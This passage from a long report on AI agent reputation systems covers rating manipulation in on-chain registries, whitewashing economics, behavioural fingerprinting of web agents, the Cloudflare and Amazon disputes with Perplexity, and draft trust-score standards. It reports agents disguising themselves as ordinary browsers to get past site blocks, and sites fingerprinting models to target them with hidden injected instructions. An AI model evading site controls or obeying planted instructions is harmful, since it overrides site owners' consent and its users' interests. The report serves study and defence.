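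Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. On Base, the median agent with a traceable payment had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating. But 70 cents is still a small incentive, so behavior in these months may be a poor guide to how hard people would try to manipulate ratings if agents handled more money.

At least 95% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a job. Reviewers might have left that evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues checked the wallets of the Base reviewers. Only 6.2% had made any payment of the type used by x402, a payment system for software agents. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but nobody can verify that from the ratings. A separate analysis of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that registered agents rarely rated one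 another.

### Finding reviewers with the same funder

A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it money before it can pay the fee to post a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first funded each reviewer, then which had first funded that wallet, and so on back to the start. They treated reviewers who traced back to the same wallet as one coordinated group. They also matched wallets across the three blockchains and excluded funders that were programs.

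This can group unrelated people. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which may send coins to thousands of customers from one wallet. The paper describes no step for removing exchange wallets, so its percentages may be too high. The method also misses operators who fund each wallet from a different source.

Payment records give a further reason to doubt some of the flags. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same rate as for ratings without proof. Yet 669 of the 770 referred to a payment that took place, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings did too. Operators may have paid their own agents or copied the references from the public ledger, but some of the flagged reviewers may have been real customers.

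The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, 80 wallets that shared a funder each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets then did nothing more. The main count excludes the Base wallets because their money had passed through a program.

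Coordinated ratings may still be honest. A firm that tests thousands of agents automatically from several wallets would leave similar traces, and many of the tags on Base concern risk checks. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. The Ethereum ratings look most like deliberate inflation, since the increase was largest, at about 16 points, for agents that offered a service.

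Whatever the motive, few of these ratings look like independent customer opinions. The share of agents left without any rating is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on the same flags. Another table in the paper gives slightly different shares of 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard, which they have not yet built or tested:

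- a common test of whether a registered agent is active, so that directories can hide placeholders
- a fixed unit and range for each tag, and one standard tag for an overall rating
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain one, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- proof of a real payment or job behind each rating, or at least a separate count of ratings that have it
- a cost that rises with a rating's influence, such as a deposit that the reviewer loses if the rating turns out to be false
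- a standard filter that groups reviewers by funder and limits what each group can contribute.

The second and third are easy to justify, since they would stop one absurd number from deciding a score. The others have drawbacks. Requiring proof of payment would stop people from rating an agent they never paid, but an operator could pay its own agent $100 and lose only the fees. A deposit might discourage honest customers, who gain little from leaving a rating. Filtering reviewers by funder could treat everyone who used the same exchange as a single reviewer.

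More proof would also reduce privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that the registries already create a permanent public record of which agents and customers have dealt with each other. It proposes credentials that would let an agent prove a fact, such as an audit score, without adding to that record.

### Starting again under a new name

Honest ratings would not prevent whitewashing. An operator could still build up a good record, steal from its customers and register a new agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. In the model, an agent's reputation has two parts, how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them, and both bring in business. In each period the agent either serves its customers honestly, choosing how much to spend on quality, or takes the money they have entrusted to it.

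Leaving quality aside, the agent gains from theft if:

amount stolen > value of the business lost + deposit lost + cost of starting again

Suppose an agent earns 500 per period and could steal 6,000. It discounts future income at 5% per period, so 500 in the next period is worth about 476 today. The only cost of starting again is the lost business.

If the agent loses its identity for good, it gives up 500 in every future period, which is worth 500/0.05, or 10,000, today, so it stays honest. But if a new identity restores its business after ten periods, it gives up only ten payments, worth 500 × (1 − 1.05^−10)/0.05, or about 3,860, so it steals and comes out about 2,140 ahead. Theft becomes unprofitable only if rebuilding the business takes at least 19 periods.

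Another way is to require a deposit, or stake, that the agent forfeits if it cheats. With a stake of 2,500, the theft costs the agent about 6,360 in total, so it stays honest again.

That calculation assumes the stake earns 5% while the agent can't touch it. If it earns nothing, the agent gives up 125 per period by leaving the money there, and its honest business is worth only 375 per period. The same stake is then too small:

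| After the theft | Total loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its identity for good | 10,000 | Stays honest |
| A new identity restores the business after ten periods | 3,860 | Steals |
| The same, with a stake of 2,500 that earns 5% | 6,360 | Stays honest |
| The same, with a stake of 2,500 that earns nothing | 5,400 | Steals |

In the last case, the stake would have to be almost 3,500 and would cost an honest agent about 174 per period, more than a third of its income. Gatta and colleagues therefore suggest investing the stakes to earn a return.

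A better reputation can also make theft more tempting. Suppose a longer record raises the agent's income to 600 per period but leads customers to trust it with 15,000. Its future business is now worth 12,000, so it steals even if it can never come back. A stake of 2,500 would not stop it. Gatta and colleagues prove that temptation can grow with reputation if the amount an agent can steal rises fast enough compared with the value of staying honest. In their model, the stake is a share of the money the agent handles, so it grows with the temptation.

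An agent that robs a customer might not even need a new name to keep a good reputation. Because the registry uses a plain average, a zero from that customer would lower the most-rated agent's score only from 99.9 to 99.8. In the model, cheating is more attractive when an agent keeps part of its good record afterwards than when it must start over. A proposed add-on, Trustless Agents Plus (TAP), would link an agent's identities on different blockchains and keep its penalties even if the operator later removed a link. This would work only if the operator kept the main identity.

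### What stakes and waiting periods cost honest agents

The interest is only part of the cost of a stake. A small developer may not have 2,500 to put down. An honest agent can also lose its stake by mistake, and a 2% chance of that in each period would cost it 50 per period on average. Someone also has to decide who cheated, and one contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread suggested a human jury, validators with stakes of their own or a vote, with part of the forfeited money going to the customer. Such a process could catch a missing payment fairly reliably but would have more trouble judging a complaint that an agent's advice was poor.

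The same contributor argued that an operator with ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand stakes. That is true, but the operator gets the stakes back if nobody detects the fakes, so the only lasting cost is the interest on that money.

Without stakes, newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in 2001 in work on "cheap pseudonyms," which are names that people can easily drop and replace. If a cheater can return as a newcomer, nobody can treat newcomers better than they are willing to treat known cheaters.

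In the example, relying parties could deter the theft by keeping every new agent out of normal business for 19 periods. An honest newcomer would then lose about 6,040, the same as a thief who started again. Alternatively, they could keep the ten-period wait and add a registration fee of about 2,140. A fee doesn't require anyone to judge who cheated, but honest agents never get it back. A thin file is a bigger disadvantage for an agent than for a borrower because a relying party can't tell a real beginner from a cheater who has just returned.

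A permanent identity would remove much of this burden, since a newcomer could prove that it had no earlier record. The identity would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can copy or replace its software at any time. Operators would then have to identify themselves to someone, which an open registry does not require.

### Limiting how much fake identities can steal

AgentValve, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money can reach agents that honest participants have little reason to trust, rather than trying to identify fake ratings. Each agent chooses which others to trust and up to what amount, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can cover it.

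Suppose two honest agents each trust a cheating agent up to $10. The cheater creates four Sybil identities that trust one another up to $1,000. Every payment from the honest agents to this group still has to pass through one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents can lose at most $20 in total, no matter how many identities the cheater creates.

While a payment is pending, the system sets aside the trust that supports it. Good or neutral feedback makes that trust available again, and bad feedback permanently removes it. A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To limit this damage, the system requires a buyer to pay honest sellers before it can do any, and caps the length of each chain of trust. With a cap of four links, an attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid.

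In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, possible losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That is cheap for a $100 order but expensive for many of today's agents, because the median paid agent on Base had received only $0.70 in total.

The guarantee depends on an initial group of honest agents that everyone trusts, and someone has to choose them. A new seller still has to pay one of these agents a fee for its first link. A cheater could also serve honest customers well until they trusted it with larger amounts, and then steal, much as the creators of synthetic identities pay their bills before they disappear.

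### Open ratings and closed scores

The figures from these registries can't show how much of the evidence in closed scoring systems is fake. HUMAN Security's trust levels, for example, don't depend on ratings from strangers, so ratings from a thousand new wallets would not improve an agent's level. An operator could still imitate good behavior or return under a new name. Measuring how often that works, and what it costs, would require the company's own data.

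A closed system may therefore be harder to game, but outsiders have less chance to find its mistakes. Xiong and colleagues could recalculate scores and trace reviewers because every rating was public. Outsiders can't do the same for an agent that a closed system has wrongly marked as untrustworthy. The registries don't provide this check either, because they record ratings but not which agents a relying party turned away. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

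## Recognizing and blocking web agents by their behavior

Registering an agent under ERC-8004 gives it a public ID number. Most agents that visit a shop or ticket site show no such number, and many look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Some sites and security firms therefore try to recognize agents by how they type, scroll and click. Someone has to work out whose pattern it is before it can be given a trust score.

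### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how seven web agents and 56 undergraduates behaved on a website the researchers built to record visitors' actions. Five of the agents were commercial: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. The undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. Each visitor had a separate page address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record.

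The site collected 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 features of behavior, such as the time between keystrokes and the path of the mouse. A classifier learned from 80% of the visits and then predicted the visitor in each of the rest.

The researchers measured its success with a number called F1. It combines precision, the share of visits labeled as Comet (for example) that really came from Comet, with recall, the share of Comet's visits that got that label:

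F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier had an average F1 of 0.82 with browser features alone and 0.999 with behavior alone, and it made no mistakes when it used both. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, while one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

The browser features failed mainly on Atlas, Claude and Browser Use, which had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The researchers ran Atlas only on that Mac but ran the other two on other computers as well. In the training data, this fingerprint therefore came most often from Atlas, so the classifier labeled all three as Atlas.

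The agents and the students were easy to tell apart by their behavior. Atlas pasted its text, Claude normally filled in a whole field in one step, and Browser Use pressed keys about 5 milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly. Their mouse pointers moved across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

The perfect result for people comes from only about 110 student visits, so the true error rate could still be almost 3%. On a site where nearly all visitors are people, that rate would produce many false alarms, as it does in card fraud detection. Undergraduates are also a narrow sample. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager, or who can't use a mouse, may leave some of the same traces as an agent.

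The classifier also did worse on a task it had not seen in training:

| Task missing from training | F1, behavior only | F1, behavior and browser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Browser features helped here because they do not depend on the task. But five of the seven agents ran on a few computers belonging to the researchers, whereas a real product runs on many thousands. The figures in the last column may therefore be too high for ordinary traffic.

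A site that wants to act during the visit must also identify agents quickly. Using behavior alone, the classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy, and most agents had finished the task by then. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute.

Wang and colleagues then turned on the AI bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan and ran the agents again. Six of the seven finished their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots. It also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet were running on the researchers' computers and kept working.

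The comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on thousands of labeled visits by the same agents to this site. Cloudflare's tools have to work on sites for which they have no such data. The test also did not cover Cloudflare's paid service. FP-Agent can't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data.

### Fourteen models

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tested whether a website can tell which language model an agent uses. The researchers put 14 models into the same surrounding software, which showed each model screenshots of the page and carried out its clicks and keystrokes. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, split into four sets. A script on the page recorded 41 features of the agent's behavior and nothing about the browser.

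The best F1 was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was 73 to 79%, depending on the set, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. Random guessing would give about 7%. Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much those pauses varied.

The classifier needed a fairly long visit to approach its full performance. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits.

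The researchers also changed one condition at a time between training and testing, sometimes with fewer models:

| What changed | Models | F1 without the change | F1 with the change | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, on the same website | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Surrounding software | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to the agent | 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
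| Program that runs the model on the server | 3 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.33 |

When the software around the model changed, the classifier did about as well as guessing, and on one set of tasks it did clearly worse than guessing. The fingerprint is therefore specific to the combination of model and software, so a site can't use it to recognize the same model in another product.

In most cases, more training made the classifier accurate again. A classifier trained on both kinds of surrounding software reached 0.74 to 0.81 on either one. Retraining on the new instructions brought the F1 back to 0.96. Random pauses between actions also made the original classifier less accurate, but they mostly did not affect a retrained one. An operator can therefore avoid recognition for a while by changing its agent's habits, but a site can catch up by collecting new examples and retraining.

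A site will also get visits from models its classifier was not trained on. To test this, the researchers left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether its visits looked less familiar than those of the known models. For most models the area under the curve was above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks, which means its visits tended to look more familiar than those of the models in the training data.

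Lugoloobi and colleagues see fingerprinting mainly as a danger to users. A hostile site that recognizes the model can choose the hidden instructions most likely to mislead it, and show every other visitor a page without them.

An auditor who can give an agent orders can identify its model more easily. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings of characters into tools that accept only exact formatting, then recorded which errors came up and how the agents tried to fix them. With 50 such requests, they correctly identified which of six models an agent was using 96% of the time, even though five of the six had instructions to pose as the sixth. With one request, they were right 65% of the time. The models all date from 2024, and the software around them stayed the same throughout. A marketplace could use this method to check a seller's claim about its model.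 A shop normally can't, because it only sees what the visiting agent does on its own.

### What a fingerprint identifies

FP-Agent recognized products, each combining a model with its surrounding software. Lugoloobi and colleagues recognized models, provided the surrounding software was known. Neither experiment tested whether operators or users could be identified. Anyone can run Browser Use, for example, so a careful company and a spammer could produce much the same pattern of behavior.

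Browser features such as screen size and fonts may identify the machine an agent runs on rather than the agent's software. If that machine is the user's own computer, the features might help to tell one user from another. When the agent runs in the cloud, they describe the operator's servers, which all its users share. A site that combines browser features and behavior in one score may therefore be rating the software and the machine together.

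A distinctive behavior pattern isn't a sign of quality either. Among the 14 models, the correlation between how recognizable a model was and how well it answered research questions was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Two users of one assistant

Suppose Maria uses an AI assistant to buy a train ticket, and Tom uses the same assistant to test stolen card numbers. The ticket site recognizes the assistant by its behavior and keeps one record for it. In a week, the assistant makes 2,000 visits. Tom is responsible for 400, all abusive. Of the other 1,600, 16 (1%) go wrong for various reasons.

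Of the 2,000 visits, 416 (20.8%) are bad. If the site blocks every agent with more than 10% bad visits, it stops Tom but also turns away 1,584 harmless visits, including Maria's.

Now suppose they both use a much bigger assistant, with 400,000 visits a week. Tom's 400 abusive visits raise its share of bad visits only from 1% to 1.1%, so the site lets him in. A site that scores the whole product can therefore block honest users of a small assistant and let in an abusive user of a large one.

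The site could rate customer accounts as well as products. It would then block Tom's account in both cases and leave Maria's alone, although Tom could open another account. Account ratings only work once the visitor has logged in. A site that wants to stop an agent on the first page can judge it only by its product, unless the browser features identify the user.

### An update that changes the pattern

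Suppose the small assistant's operator releases a new version overnight that handles pages differently, and so types and scrolls differently. FP-Agent reports some drift of this kind. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times during the study, probably because OpenAI had changed the underlying system. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not follow any model through an update. Their nearest evidence is the drop from 0.92 to 0.44 when only the agent's instructions changed.

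If the classifier can label an agent "unknown", the next morning the assistant will lose its record and become a newcomer with a thin file. If the classifier must choose among known agents, it will give the assistant another agent's name and record. Either outcome would help an assistant with a bad record and hurt one with a good record, though neither assistant has behaved any better or worse.

The site can fit a new classifier in about three seconds, but it first needs correctly labeled examples of the new version. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected all their visits in about three days, and about a third of the data would have been nearly enough. So a site that runs the new version itself might catch up within a day or so, if it knows there has been an update.

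Conversely, an operator may fix a serious fault, such as an assistant buying two tickets when the user wants one, without changing how the assistant types or scrolls. The site would still recognize the assistant and penalize it for the old fault.

### The mixed credit file

Credit bureaus sometimes put one person's debts in another person's file, for instance when a father and son share a name and address. The closest parallel among web agents is the confusion over Atlas. A site that relied on browser features would have recorded some of Claude's visits as Atlas's and blamed Atlas for anything Claude did wrong. Better evidence solves this problem, as a date of birth does for the father and son.

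The site was right that Maria and Tom used the same assistant, and the record of that assistant is accurate, so better evidence would not help Maria. A more precise fingerprint would only link her more firmly to what Tom did.

Maria would also find the record hard to dispute. A borrower can tell the bureau that a loan isn't theirs, but Maria can't make the same objection, because her assistant is the one in the file. Her complaint is that the site rated the wrong thing. The operator could contest a wrong match, but only if it learned of the match and had logs showing where its agent had been at the time.

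### Legitimate agents that look suspicious

*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on traffic that the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs saw at its customers' sites from July to September 2026. Arkose classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. In 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions, the agent disclosed no verified identity, so a site that blocked every agent without one would have turned away nearly all of these sessions.

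One agent, Instinct, uses techniques that Arkose associates with attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk, but Arkose linked none of them to an attack. Arkose also found no attacks by Meta's Muse, which appears on networks as a Chrome browser. Muse's sessions grew more than 30-fold in September.

Arkose sells tools for telling good agents from bad ones, so it benefits from figures that make the task look difficult. It also decided which sessions were legitimate, so any attack it missed would count as legitimate, and nobody outside the company can check how often that happened. The Instinct figure is still a useful warning about scores based on appearance. If Arkose is right about the attacks, a site that blocked Instinct for looking risky would have lost nearly all visits from Instinct's users without preventing any attacks.

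### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is an emerging method that lets an agent prove its identity so the site doesn't have to infer it. The operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs part of its request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the agent's name into a request but can't produce the signature without the secret key.

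This would solve several problems above. The key can stay the same when the operator updates the agent, so the agent keeps its record. Claude's visits would no longer be added to Atlas's record. A site would also know whom to contact about a fault. Several security firms, including HUMAN Security and DataDome, now check such signatures along with their other evidence.

A signature shows who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent will behave well. If the operator uses one key for everyone, the signature also doesn't distinguish one user from another. The operator could add a code for each user, but sites could then track people across visits. A key in the public code of an open-source agent such as Browser Use would not be secret, so each person who runs the agent would need their own key, and a new key starts with no record of past behavior.

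The main limit of signing is that it is voluntary. According to Wang and colleagues, Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern did not take part, and agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign. Operators may have good reason not to sign, since they benefit only if sites treat signed agents better than anonymous ones. In the test of Cloudflare's free plan, the only agent it fully blocked was Manus, which probably identified itself.

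### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots that its customers can admit to their sites. Perplexity runs an AI search engine that fetches web pages to answer questions. In August 2025 Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list and began to block traffic that it attributed to the company but that did not carry the company's name.

Cloudflare explained the decision in a blog post. Some customers had barred Perplexity's declared bots and complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages. Cloudflare's engineers then set up new websites that no search engine had listed and that barred all bots in robots.txt. When they asked Perplexity about these sites, it described their contents. Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked the declared bot, requests came from what looked like Chrome on a Mac, using network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated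 this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and identified it using machine learning and network signals.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had probably mistaken traffic from Browserbase, which rents automated browsers to many customers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, that would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it. Perplexity also argued that an assistant is not crawling the web when it opens a page in response to a user's question, and complained that Cloudflare would not explain its method.

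The test sites are good evidence that Perplexity could reach pages whose owners had barred bots, but they don't show that it sent all of those millions of requests each day. That claim depends on a fingerprint that outsiders can't examine. Browserbase's customer records would be better evidence of who sent the requests. Perplexity could have broken the rules on the test sites and still be right about most of the disputed traffic.

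Cloudflare, which earns money by protecting websites from bots, gathered the evidence against Perplexity, judged it and carried out the block. Perplexity could complain to Cloudflare, answer in public or go to court, but it had no independent body to turn to outside the courts and fewer rights than a person with a wrong entry in a credit file.

### Amazon and Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity went to court over Comet, a web browser whose AI feature, the Assistant, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant's requests. Amazon says that Perplexity disguised the Assistant as a normal Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity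 has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports.

Amazon tried technical blocks, sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The two sides disagreed about who, legally, was entering Amazon's computers when a customer used the Assistant, though both knew whose product it was.

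On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off the site while the case continued. According to the JOLT Digest, the court held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission in addition to the customer's consent. The court followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes that case as establishing that a platform may shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

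The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on March 17. A three-judge panel of the court threw it out on August 4.

Their decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes:

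1. The customer tells the Assistant what to buy.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go and what to click.
4. The customer's computer carries them out on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore held that the customer "accessed" Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

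Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. They also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges' opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

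The decision concerns only the two hacking laws, this agent and the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the district court. A court could treat an agent differently if its operator controls it more closely or its servers contact the shop directly. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run in the cloud, so their operators might have a weaker defense than Perplexity, even when the agents do the same shopping.

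Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, thinks the judges ruled correctly. It argues on both technical and legal grounds that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The court denied Amazon's request on September 10, 2026.

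If the customer counts as the visitor, the customer may also be responsible for the visit. A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against customers. Such claims would at least treat Maria and Tom separately, since each would be responsible only for their own use. But Maria could also face a claim for breaking a shop's no-agents rule that she had never read.

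Perplexity had far better means of challenging Amazon in court than it had of challenging Cloudflare. It could see Amazon's arguments, answer them before independent judges, and have the order suspended within eight days. Few small operators could afford to do this, and no shopper would do it over one failed purchase.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let the Assistant in. Amazon may still try to recognize and block it, and now has more reason to, because it can't currently rely on the hacking laws to keep the Assistant out. If Amazon's detector mistakes a customer for an agent, or one agent for another, the ruling gives the customer or the agent's operator no way to correct the mistake.

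## A proposal to build credit bureaus for agents

A borrower can dispute a mistake in a credit file with the bureau, but an agent's operator usually has nobody comparable to turn to. Chris Hood of the company Nomotic has proposed a standard, the AGTP Trust and Verification Specification (AGTP-TRUST), that would bring credit bureaus into agent scoring. He invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, along with new firms, to become "trust providers". A bureau would collect signed records of what agents had done, apply its own formula and publish a signed score.

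Version 03 appeared on October 30, 2026. It is one person's Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and it expires in May 2027. Hood calls it an early working draft in which the parts of the score and the method of computing it are still placeholders.

### From 0 to 1

AGTP-TRUST rates identity and behavior separately. An agent reaches Tier 1 if its operator proves their identity, for example by showing control of a web domain. In Tier 2, the operator only claims to belong to an organization. Tier 3 is for testing. A Tier 1 agent can have a poor trust score of 0.30, and a Tier 2 agent can have a good one of 0.85. However, Tier 2 agents are allowed to do little more than look things up unless they obtain a further certificate.

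The draft defines only three scores. Zero means the issuer has evidence against the agent, 0.50 means it has too little evidence either way, and 1.00 means it has complete evidence in the agent's favor, which should be rare. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60.

The draft does not tie scores to probabilities. A FICO score meant the same risk at every bureau, but two trust providers could both give 0.70 to agents that misbehave at very different rates. If one provider starts new agents at 0.45 and another at 0.55, a site with a cutoff of 0.50 would reject the first provider's new agents and admit the second's, though neither provider knows anything about them. An agent whose score has fallen below 0.40 could also raise it by registering again. A provider could prevent this by tracking the owner's ID, but the draft does not require providers to carry a bad record over to the new registration.

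A score can combine five dimensions:

- provenance, or how well the operator has proved the agent's identity
- attestation, which is technical evidence of what software was running
- behavioral history, including exceeded permissions and budgets, and time in service
- peer reputation, for which the draft has no method yet
- compliance with policies, such as cooperation with audits.

In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioral history and 0.85 for compliance, and has no score for peer reputation. The plain average of the four is 0.825, but the agent's overall score is 0.78. The issuer may combine the dimensions however it likes, but the operator can't tell how much a better behavioral history would raise the score.

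Hood describes the formula as the issuer's intellectual property. The draft recommends that issuers publish a description of the method and the weights, but they can keep both secret and still comply.

### Scores that expire in 30 seconds

Every score carries the time when the issuer computed it. The more an agent wants to do, the fresher its score should be:

| What the agent wants to do | Recommended maximum age of the score |
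|---|---|
| Read or search | 24 hours |
| Run a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Change something outside, such as a record | 5 minutes |
| Pass elevated powers to another agent | 1 minute |
| Make a purchase | 30 seconds |

Relying parties may choose other limits on a score's age, but they must not base a decision on a score older than their own limit. They also choose the cutoff score and what happens below it.

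The 30-second limit fits badly with another recommendation, that issuers update the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. A score updated every five minutes is less than 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, and a shop that followed the table would have to ignore it the rest of the time. Keeping one agent's score within the limit all day would take an update every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day.

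A new score can also be based on old evidence. If a provider recorded someone else's misconduct under an agent's ID last year, a score calculated ten seconds ago may still reflect that mistake.

### What the draft leaves out

AGTP-TRUST adopts many features of credit reporting: lasting identifiers, evidence from many sources, proprietary formulas, competing issuers, and relying parties that set their own cutoffs. It includes much less of what Congress added to protect borrowers.

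| | US credit reporting | AGTP-TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A lender must tell an applicant when a report contributed to a refusal | No duty to tell anyone about a refusal |
| Access | People can see their files | The score is in the agent's identity document, where the operator can read it; no right to see the evidence |
| Correction | The bureau must investigate a dispute and delete what it can't verify | No procedure |
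| Expiry | Most bad records disappear after seven years | Limits on the age of a score, none on the age of the records behind it |
| Liability | Bureaus that break the law face lawsuits and penalties | Safeguards against forged scores, but no remedy for a genuine score that is wrong |

None of the five gaps is on the draft's list of work for later versions. Hood does mention that credit bureaus have already built dispute and correction processes and could extend them to agents.

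The law requires the bureaus to have those processes for consumers, however. Businesses, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not protect, have fared worse. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Dun & Bradstreet, which reports on businesses, had no clear, consistent and reliable way for them to get errors fixed, and that it sold them products that supposedly improved their reports but often did little. A trust provider with no legal duty to the agents it scores might behave the same way.

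### Formulas that anyone can check

Other designers publish the whole formula. HCS-25, a draft standard from the group Hashgraph Online, converts evidence about an agent, model or tool to marks from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. The example in Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* has marks of 99.7 for availability, 73.1 for marketplace feedback, 92.3 and 85 for checks on its output, and 86 for arithmetic, which counts half:

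(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 = 87.4

That matches the published total, but the check confirms only the arithmetic. One input is the ERC-8004 feedback registry, where researchers flagged most reviewers as Sybil identities.

The default weights are also odd. Customer feedback from ERC-8004 has a weight of 1, while results from a contest in which chatbots compete in pairs have a weight of 6. An entry with 100 for availability, 20 for feedback and 90 in the contest would score 82.5 despite the low feedback, though anyone can see how that score was calculated. According to Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25* status page, the lists of signals and weights are still in progress. The group calls its scores "contestable", but its overview names nobody who would decide a challenge.

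Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposed a simpler formula that uses only the past 90 days:

score = 400 × task success rate × task volume + 600 × payment success rate × payment volume

Task volume rises from 0 to 1 as the agent completes up to 100 browser tasks, and payment volume does the same over 50 paid transactions. In Stone's example, an agent succeeds in 76 of 80 tasks and 38 of 40 transactions. That gives 304 + 456, or 760 points out of 1,000. Anyone with the formula can see that the 759 on the sample certificate is one point too low, probably because of a rounding error.

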